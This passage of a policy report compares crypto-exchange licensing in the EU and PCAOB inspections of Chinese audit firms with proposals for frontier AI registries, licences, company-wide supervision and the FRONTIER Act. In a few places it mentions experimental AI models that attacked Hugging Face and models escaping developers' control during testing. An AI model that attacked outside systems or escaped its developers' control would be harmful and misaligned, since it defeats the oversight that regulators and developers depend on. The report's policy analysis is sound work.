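
FTX's customers in Japan did much better. After large thefts from exchanges there, Japan had required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own and to store nearly all of the coins offline. FTX's Japanese subsidiary had to follow these rules to serve Japanese customers, who could withdraw their assets again from February 2023. Most customers of the main exchange had to wait until 2025 for repayment. This is only one comparison, and the Japanese business was small. But FTX's founder controlled both companies, and the customers who got their money back sooner had a supervisor in their own country.

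### One licence for 27 countries

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, requires a licence based on where a company's customers are, as New York does. Since 1 July 2026, no company may offer crypto services to EU clients without one, as CoinGeek's *EU regulator clarifies expectations ahead of MiCA deadline* (2026) explains. The exception is that a company outside the EU may serve clients who approach it on their own initiative. Approval from one member state's regulator lets a company operate across the EU, so an exchange that wants European customers can choose which country supervises it.

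Several large exchanges chose Malta. By July 2025, Malta had authorised four companies, including OKX and Crypto.com, according to Cointelegraph's *Malta’s MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* (2025). OKX received its licence in January. In April, another Maltese authority fined OKX's local company $1.2 million for violations dating back to 2023.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, published a review of Malta's work that July. BusinessNow.mt reports that the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) fully met expectations for staff and resources, largely met them for supervision, and only partially met them for authorisation. When it approved an exchange, it had not resolved questions about the company's business plan, governance, conflicts of interest, computer security and controls on money laundering. The reviewers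 thought the process should have been "more thorough". Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that they also found it unclear why the MFSA had not made the company fix its main deficiencies before authorising it. A regulator has the most leverage over a company just before authorising it. Afterwards the company may have customers in 27 countries, and withdrawing its licence would hurt them too.

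The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and stressed its overall result, "largely meeting expectations". Its head of supervision, Christopher Buttigieg, told BusinessNow.mt that the MFSA would carry out all the recommendations by the end of September. He also said that when Malta began licensing crypto companies under its own earlier law, it started with more than 180 and licensed only 13. If the regulator's own account is accurate, Malta has not approved every company that sought a licence.

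Incentives might explain the weak authorisation process. Lack of staff does not, since ESMA was satisfied with the MFSA's staffing. Malta has less to lose from a mistake than the countries where most of the customers live, because only about one in 800 EU residents lives in Malta. If a licensed exchange failed and lost €800 million belonging to customers spread evenly across the EU, Maltese residents would lose about €1 million, while Malta would have received the exchange's local jobs, fees and taxes. A regulator that cares about its reputation will still try to do the job well, and ESMA didn't accuse the MFSA of lowering its standards to attract business.

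Other regulators drew that conclusion. The president of France's market regulator spoke of a "race to the bottom", according to CoinGeek's *ECB backs centralized oversight of major crypto firms*, and the agency hinted that it might try to block companies licensed elsewhere. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the authorisation and supervision of every crypto company to ESMA, as Walkers' *EU CryptoReg Roundup* (2026) describes. The European Central Bank supported the plan, but Malta opposed it and suggested that other countries were jealous of Malta's success.

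National governments accepted only part of the proposal. Finance ministers agreed on 9 October 2026 that ESMA should immediately take over supervision of only the most significant cross-border crypto companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a lobbying firm's newsletter, estimates that this means 10 to 15 companies and adds that national authorities, acting together, could still pause most of ESMA's decisions. The EU's financial services commissioner said the Commission "deeply regrets" the compromise, according to Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026). The ministers still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

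The compromise could still deal with much of the problem, because the largest exchanges hold most of the customers' money. But smaller exchanges could keep choosing their regulator, and might have a reason to stay just below the size at which ESMA would take over.

### Who chooses the supervisor

Kraken could accept New York's licence or give up its customers there, and it gave them up because they were worth little to it. FTX could choose the Bahamas and still keep most of its customers around the world, so the Bahamian authorities had little leverage over it if it disliked their questions. An exchange that wants to sell in Europe has to accept a European licence, but it can still avoid a regulator it considers too strict.

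When companies can choose where to register, a register mostly attracts those that find its terms convenient. If it raises its standard, some of them move to another register, and their customers may not notice any difference. Companies can't escape by registering elsewhere if they must register to serve a particular market, but the pressure to comply depends on how much that market is worth to them. Kraken gave up the market of a single state, New York, whereas Binance cheated rather than lose its best American customers.

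The EU's AI Act avoids Malta's problem because the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models. A developer that moves its European office from Dublin to Valletta keeps the same supervisor. American states could create the problem by accepting one another's registrations. A developer could then register in whichever state required the least and use that registration in all the others.

Requiring firms to register wherever they sell suits crypto exchanges especially well because their customers bear most of the losses when they fail. If a regulator that can cut off an exchange's sales does its job badly, its own residents usually suffer. An AI accident, however, could harm people in a country where the developer sells nothing, so that country's regulator would have no sales to cut off.

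## Foreign audit firms: inspection won by the threat of delisting

The United States used access to its stock exchanges as leverage to inspect audit firms in China. Chinese companies such as Alibaba raise money by selling shares on those exchanges, but China had for years kept American inspectors from examining the companies' auditors. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares unless the inspectors were let in. China signed an agreement to admit them 20 months later.

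### Registered but closed to inspectors

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, who can't see the company's books. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB and accept its inspections, wherever the firm is based. Inspections are annual for firms with more than 100 listed clients and take place at least every three years for most others. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the work papers, which record what the auditors tested and what evidence they found.

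The PCAOB can fine a firm or end its registration, and a firm that loses its registration can no longer audit American-listed companies. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the board revoked the registrations of 97 firms at once in November 2026, the most in its history.

The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. But PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) says its access to registered firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had "always been obstructed". Chinese authorities cited laws on state secrets, among other grounds, according to DLA Piper (2022). Work papers can be sensitive. The auditor of a state oil company, for instance, may keep copies of the company's contracts with the government. Since March 2020, Chinese securities law has also forbidden anyone to give such documents to a foreign regulator without official approval, so an audit firm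 in Shanghai could not cooperate on its own.

American regulators had tried milder methods. In 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with Chinese regulators on sharing documents for investigations, but the agreement yielded little and did not cover routine inspections. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding work papers. A judge ordered a six-month ban in 2014, but it never took effect, and the firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. A ban was hard to carry out because it would have left many large Chinese companies without an auditor and hurt their American shareholders.

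### The trading ban and the agreement

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The scandal helped pass the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which was already before Congress and became law on 18 December 2020.

Under the Act, the PCAOB determines each year whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. The SEC then names the listed companies that used those firms, as its then chair, Gensler, explained in *Statement on the PCAOB’s Actions* (2021). After three consecutive years without inspection, a company's shares can no longer trade on an American exchange, according to Securities Law Blog's *Final Rules On The Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2022). Unlike in the earlier case, the Act punished the audit firms' clients, which had far more money at stake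 and more influence in Beijing. It also required the SEC to impose the ban, so Chinese officials could not simply wait for the regulator to back down.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2020 | The Act becomes law |
| 16 December 2021 | The PCAOB finds that it cannot inspect completely in mainland China or Hong Kong |
| March 2022 | The SEC names the first companies at risk; the PCAOB opens three investigations |
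| April 2022 | China's securities regulator begins to help with the PCAOB's requests for documents |
| 26 August 2022 | The PCAOB and two Chinese authorities sign an agreement on access |
| September to November 2022 | The PCAOB tests the agreement in Hong Kong |
| 15 December 2022 | The PCAOB finds that it had full access in 2022 and withdraws its earlier finding |

The PCAOB (2021) blamed the positions of Chinese authorities for its lack of access, and its report listed dozens of affected firms (Flook, 2021, in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*). The register became useful at this point because it gave the board a list of the firms' names, which the SEC could match to the companies that used them, even though it had not enabled anyone to inspect the firms.

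The agreement of August 2022 set out how the PCAOB would get what it considered complete access, which it defined by three conditions:

- It alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its staff see complete work papers, with nothing removed, and can keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

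These conditions are stricter than those for Illinois's AI audits, in which the developer chooses its auditor and can stop it from taking copies or notes.

The PCAOB then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They deliberately chose audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. On the first day of fieldwork, one firm disclosed new information, and the inspectors added another of its audits to their list. They asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to check that the Chinese authorities would keep transferring them. According to the board, the authorities met both deadlines and withheld nothing the inspectors had requested.

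Prentice, Xie and Heavey (2022) reported in *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* that the December finding removed the risk that around 200 Chinese companies would have to leave American exchanges. China's securities regulator welcomed the finding, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". Her agency had an interest in praising a law that strengthened it, but the timing supports her claim. Chinese shares fell sharply in March 2022 after the SEC named the first companies, and within days the Chinese government said it was working with American regulators on a plan. China's economy was weak that year, which gave its officials another reason to reassure foreign investors. Still, American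 regulators had asked for years without threatening a ban and had obtained nothing comparable.

### What the first inspections found

The PCAOB inspected four audits at each of two firms, mostly for financial years ending in 2021.

| Firm | Audits inspected | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen, mainland China | 4 | 4 |
| PwC Hong Kong | 4 | 3 |

The PCAOB called these rates "unacceptable". Inspectors counted a deficiency as serious if they thought the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls. The accounts themselves could still be accurate. CNN (2023) reported that KPMG Huazhen acknowledged the findings and said it had taken steps to address them.

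Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022, about 40% of audits had deficiencies this serious. If each of the eight Chinese and Hong Kong audits had also had a 40% chance, the probability of finding seven or more deficient ones would have been

8 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6 + 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.9%.

Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the inspectors chose these audits partly because they looked risky, and audits at the same firm tend to share the same faults. Williams also said that high rates are "not unexpected" when inspectors enter a jurisdiction for the first time. The results are good evidence that these two firms had serious problems that outsiders had been unable to check, but weak evidence about Chinese auditors in general. The two firms mattered to many investors, because they accounted for 40% of the market among US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors (Thomson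 Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems*).

Access also led to penalties. In November 2023 the board fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Most of the total came from PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, where many employees had shared answers to compulsory training tests. In July 2025 the board fined a small Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, $75,000 and revoked its registration over its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

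### Whether access has lasted

The December 2022 finding reset the three-year period before a ban. Later that month, Congress shortened the period to two years, so China would now have less time to obstruct inspections. The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether it still has access, and it can issue a new finding at any time. In December 2025, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings of obstruction in effect.

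In 2025, Republicans in Congress threatened the arrangement by trying to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. Williams warned that the board's agreements with foreign governments would not automatically cover the SEC, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2025* (2025). The SEC might have had to negotiate with China again. The Senate dropped the proposal because it broke the rules for budget bills.

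In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that new members of the board would examine whether "there is robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. This would be hard to rule out, because a firm could leave a sensitive document out of its work papers before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors could then read the whole file and still not learn of the document unless someone mentioned it in an interview.

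Inspections were still going on in October 2026, when the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched inspectors in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that he was the first head of the board to visit the mainland since the agreement, and that the American side said it would not lower its standards there. Access has therefore lasted more than four years, though its quality is disputed.

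### When a closed market is a strong threat

American officials learned from registration which firms audited Chinese companies, but not how well they did it. Inspectors got in only when the firms' clients were about to lose access to a market they valued. New York's AI office lacks even the legal power to inspect, which the PCAOB had but China would not let it use.

The threat worked best on companies that needed American capital, and some needed little. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They included PetroChina and China Life, which had most of their shares in mainland China and Hong Kong. Their L in the staying condition was small. They were also among the companies whose records Beijing had most reason to protect, so their departure may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to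 accept. Once they had left, the PCAOB no longer had a claim to inspect their audits.

A few companies kept their listings by changing auditors. BeiGene and Zai Lab, two drug developers with large Chinese operations, replaced their auditors in China with American firms that the PCAOB could already inspect. The switch let them avoid the ban while giving the regulator most of what it wanted.

The threat of delisting may also weaken over time. In August 2024, Alibaba made Hong Kong a primary listing alongside New York, and this opened its shares to more mainland investors. Losing the New York listing would still hurt the company, but probably less than in 2022. A government that threatens to close its market therefore has to consider how easily companies can replace it. AI developers can't replace millions of European or American customers by listing their shares elsewhere, so a similar threat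 might remain effective against them for longer.

This approach would work less well if the developer's own government objected to the inspection. China might forbid a Chinese developer to show European officials the test results for an unreleased model, and the United States might do the same for an American one. Fining the developer would achieve little, because complying would break the law at home. European officials would have to persuade the other government to allow the inspection, and that government might care more about keeping the model secret than about the developer's sales in Europe.

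## Proposals for a national register, a licence or company-wide supervision

One proposal for a national AI register would put pressure on developers through their customers, by penalising businesses that use unregistered models. American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit firms only after Congress threatened the firms' clients. New York's and Illinois's registers do not use customers to put pressure on developers.

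### A register that buyers check

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued that governments know only what AI developers choose to tell them. They wanted governments to start by finding out who is training the most capable models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who was then advising OpenAI on policy, restated the proposal in 2026. The original threshold for registration was just above GPT-4, the largest model available in 2023. Hadfield explains that this marked the limit of what the government knew, rather than the level at which models become dangerous.

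Developers would tell the registry a model's size, the data and computing power used to train it, the safety tests they ran, and what they know about its abilities and risks. These reports would be confidential, and developers would not have to hand over the model itself. They also would not have to run any particular test or meet any safety standard. A developer could lose its registration for hiding a known danger, but if it had never looked for dangers, it could truthfully report that it knew of none.

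Hadfield compares the buyers' role to that of employers, who must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, and would face penalties if they didn't. Hadfield's "off-switch" would let officials suspend the registration if they discovered a serious danger, and the model's customers would then have to stop using it.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a report from the think tank Convergence Analysis that Hadfield co-wrote, work out a more detailed design. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these example thresholds:

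- 10^26 training operations, the figure that California and New York also use
- 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word)
- 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- 10^23 training operations, if the model specialises in a high-risk field such as biological weapons or hacking, or has made dangerous work in one easier

The public could search a list of registered models, each with its own number, but most of each filing would stay secret. Developers would review their entries twice a year. To save paperwork, they could group similar models into a family and file a full entry only when a new version exceeded the family's most capable one by, for example, 20%. Read literally, this would let a developer double its training compute in five steps of 15% without a new full entry (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), although the twice-yearly review should reveal the change.

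### How the register would bind a foreign developer

Suppose a developer in Singapore has no office, staff or assets in the United States, and an American bank wants to use its model to answer customers' questions.

1. The bank asks for the model's registration number, because it risks a fine for using an unregistered model.
2. The developer files its confidential description with the American registry.
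3. The registry adds the model to the public list and issues a digital certificate.
4. The bank checks the certificate before it signs a contract. Its software then keeps checking, perhaps every time it sends the model a question.
5. Months later, the registry learns that the model can break into computer systems without help, and suspends its registration. The bank's next check fails, and it has to stop using the model.

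The government never has to find the developer or collect money from it. The chance of collecting a penalty, q, was close to zero for Clearview but is close to one for an American bank. The developer registers because it would otherwise lose the bank's business, which is L in the staying condition.

Suspension could also punish false filings. If the developer earned $10 billion a year from American businesses, each day of suspension would cost it about $27 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a suspension of just over seven days would outweigh the $20 million the developer in the earlier example gained by hiding a bad test result. But the bank and thousands of other customers would also lose access to the model, so officials might hesitate. The six-month ban on Chinese audit firms in 2014 never took effect for much the same reason.

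Buyers would also need some way to tell whether a model was large enough to need registration. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. A dishonest developer could give a false guarantee, and the buyer could do little to check it. The register would therefore work best on developers that have a reputation to protect and many large customers.

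### Open weights, internal models and foreign buyers

If a developer publishes a model's weights, businesses can run the model on their own computers without connecting to the developer, so the software check in the bank example would have no connection to interrupt. The government could still make it illegal for companies to use a suspended model, and most large companies would probably obey, but criminals would keep their copies. McKernon and colleagues accept that nobody can control open models after release, and suggest that governments may need to demand more evidence of safety beforehand. A register with no safety standard can't require that evidence.

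Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open model that it downloads for internal use. She notes that open models were then considerably smaller than GPT-4, so the register would not have covered them. Their size would be a weak basis for a permanent exemption, because developers can release larger open models at any time.

The gap for internal use is more serious. A developer that keeps a model to itself has no buyer to check its registration. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before a developer gives members of the public access to a model. They acknowledge that a model could escape control during testing, or that someone could steal it, but argue that earlier filings would be less reliable and would burden developers with paperwork for models they never release. They want governments to gain visibility into development later,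 once they have the staff and the industry's cooperation. The experimental models that attacked Hugging Face would not have been on this register. The register would therefore fall short of the 2023 article's aim of finding out who is *training* the most capable models.

One fix would be to register the developer along with each model it sells. A bank could then buy from a developer only if the developer had also disclosed its internal models to the registry. Customers still couldn't tell whether the developer had left one out, but a developer that did so would risk all its sales.

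A law that covered only purchases inside the United States would miss some American use of unregistered models. An American bank could have its Dublin subsidiary buy an unregistered model and send the answers to New York. To cover this, the law would have to apply to any American company that uses the model's output, much as the EU's AI Act covers systems whose output people use in Europe. The bank could also buy an app that a software company in India had built on an unregistered model. It would then have to ask the Indian company which model the app uses, and the company might not answer truthfully.

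A buyer in Brazil with no American business would have no duties. If it used an unregistered model to attack American hospitals, officials would not have learned from the register that the model existed. Individual consumers could also escape enforcement, since McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting ordinary people. They would concentrate on the makers of phones, search engines and software, who could refuse to carry an unregistered model.

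### Licences and supervision of the whole company

Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known case for considering licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements. For enforcement, they discussed giving a supervisor legal powers or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one. But they thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risks justified.

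If a developer finds that its new model is very good at hacking, under Hadfield's register it reports the result and can start selling the model, unless officials read the filing and suspend the model quickly. Under a licence to deploy, the developer has to wait until it satisfies the authority that its safeguards are good enough. A licence to deploy would not cover a model that only employees use. A licence to develop would, but officials would have to judge a training run before anyone knew what it would produce.

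Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank examiners work in a similar way, reviewing how a bank manages its risks as a whole rather than approving each loan. This approach suits internal AI risks well because a developer's security, its monitoring of its own agents and its rules on who may run experiments affect all its models, including ones it hasn't yet named. The authority also wouldn't have to decide when a retrained model becomes a new one.

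| Proposal | When duties begin | What an authority would see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer-checked register | Before a model's release | The developer's description of the model and its tests | Commercial use, by suspending registration |
| Licence to deploy | Before a model's release | Evidence that the model meets a standard | The release |
| Licence to develop | Before training | Plans and safeguards for the training run | The training run |
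| Company-wide supervision | When the company becomes large enough | Records and practices across the company, including internal models | Practices that the law lets it order the company to change |

Company-wide duties need not be heavy. California and New York already place most of their duties on companies without letting officials inspect those companies. The term "entity-based regulation" describes whom a law covers, not how much access the authority has.

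### Thresholds, incumbents and expertise

Any threshold will miss some dangerous models. McKernon and colleagues warn that a model trained in 2030 could be far more capable than one trained with the same computing power in 2027. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well below the threshold. A threshold based on a company's spending would avoid this problem, but it could miss a small team that cheaply adapts someone else's open model to a dangerous purpose.

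The objection that licences favour established companies is much weaker against a register, because a simple filing costs little and high thresholds exempt most start-ups. A subtler risk is that customers may treat registration as a sign of safety. Hedge fund investors moved money into newly registered funds, and a cautious bank might likewise prefer a registered AI model. McKernon and colleagues suggest a logo that developers can show the public. The registry would not have checked the model's safety, so the logo could give customers more confidence than is justified.

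The American government has few people who could run a demanding scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes as too little for systematic testing. New York has set aside about two-thirds as much for its own, much less demanding law. Hadfield would begin with the registry, whose staff would gain expertise by reading every developer's filings. This is a good reason to register models before licensing them, but a new office would still need expert judgement from its first day to decide whether a danger justified a suspension that would cut off thousands of businesses.

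The federal government has already had to make such a decision without a register. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which effectively suspended access worldwide. According to Third Way, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in its earlier safety evaluations. The officials had not determined that Fable 5 was riskier than its rivals. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to federal action of this kind because it relies on powers not designed for frontier AI and gives the company no due process. Officials can evidently suspend access to an American model, so a statute might add most by setting out when they may do so and how a developer can appeal.

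Some developers suspect that a register would lead to heavier regulation. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposal is a "foot in the door", but they also list licences, mandatory shutdown switches and outside audits among the rules it could support later. The suspicion is reasonable, but the register's ability to support heavier rules is also an argument for it if those rules turn out to be necessary.

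### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and much of the federal debate has been about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same executive order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

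In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI. The bill resembled California's law in requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Political pressure can stop a state bill, but the executive order is not a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

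The White House has preferred voluntary commitments from developers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty, though it would risk its reputation and its relationship with the White House.

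OpenAI had asked for more than this. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules. Six days later, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company supported the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessments. Its position is consistent, since it also supported Illinois's audits, though one federal rule would be more convenient for it than several state rules.

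### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. Obernolte's office lists risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and continuing assessments among the bill's requirements, but does not list a register of developers or models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as California and New York, then sorts developers by money over the preceding three years.

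| Size of developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company that spent $3 billion on research and sold only $60 million of services would count as large under the bill but not under California's rules, because its revenue is too low. The bill therefore covers more of the companies that might build a powerful model without releasing it. Their frameworks must explain how they decide whether to use a model internally.

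The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Its definition includes loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would very probably have counted if the models involved were above the threshold.

A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the organisations that assess very large developers. These assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a test vague enough that two competent assessors could disagree widely about it. But unlike Illinois's auditors, an assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

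The arrangement resembles another of Hadfield's proposals, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government decides how much risk is acceptable and licenses competing private firms to write and apply the technical rules. This eases the shortage of government experts, although officials still need to know enough to tell a strict firm from a lenient one.

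A weakness of the bill is that the under secretary may raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

In an emergency, the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a model on those grounds. The fine for violations would be up to $10 million a day. A developer that earned $20 billion a year from the model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still make money. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which executives would probably fear more than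 the fine.

The bill has made little formal progress. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would extend reporting and auditing to more of the work that developers do on AI systems that help build their successors. She published a summary on 19 November but not the full text. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

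Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming everyone voted.

Other members of Congress want the government to have stronger powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would bring the United States closer to supervision, depending on what counted as proof. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress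 Ahead of Midterms* reports that three Senate Democrats also introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than by the companies.

### What one national rule would change

A developer can't escape a federal rule by moving from California to Texas. If the rule replaced all state rules on the same subject, it would also remove any regulatory reason to move. The original FRONTIER Act came close to this by barring states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's new version would set a minimum standard and let states keep more protective laws.

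Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah bill's author, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

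A floor would leave differences between states, but it could still stop most moves. In the first example, a developer left to avoid $500 million of supervision because moving cost only $300 million. Suppose a federal floor now requires $250 million of the same work in every state. The developer would save only

$500 million − $250 million = $250 million

by moving, which is less than the cost of the move, so it stays. A fairly modest national rule could therefore make it safer for California or New York to adopt a stricter one.

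A national rule doesn't reduce differences between countries. The barriers to leaving the United States don't affect a developer that starts in Singapore or Paris. If that developer wants American customers, a register that buyers check can give it a reason to register. Otherwise, the United States has to rely on the developer's own government.

McKernon and colleagues propose that countries use common reporting standards and recognise one another's registrations. A developer could then file once in Japan and satisfy the American registry too. This would save work, but developers could choose to register in a lenient country, as crypto exchanges can in the EU. Governments could mostly prevent this if they accepted the same form but each kept the power to ask for more information and to suspend the model in its own market.

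Countries would also have to decide how much of a confidential filing to share. If Japan suspended a model because it could design a dangerous virus, American officials would want to know quickly, even if nobody in the United States used the model. But a developer might tell its own government less if it expected its rivals' governments to read the filing. Registries could start by exchanging suspension notices with a short account of the danger in each case, leaving out training methods and data.

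Senator Maria Cantwell proposed something similar in October. Her plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, includes common safety standards and information-sharing among allies, and a secure emergency line to China for incidents that threaten either country. The line would help after a Chinese or American developer had lost control of a model. But neither government would learn from it beforehand what the other country's developers were running internally, and neither has much reason to let the other's inspectors check.
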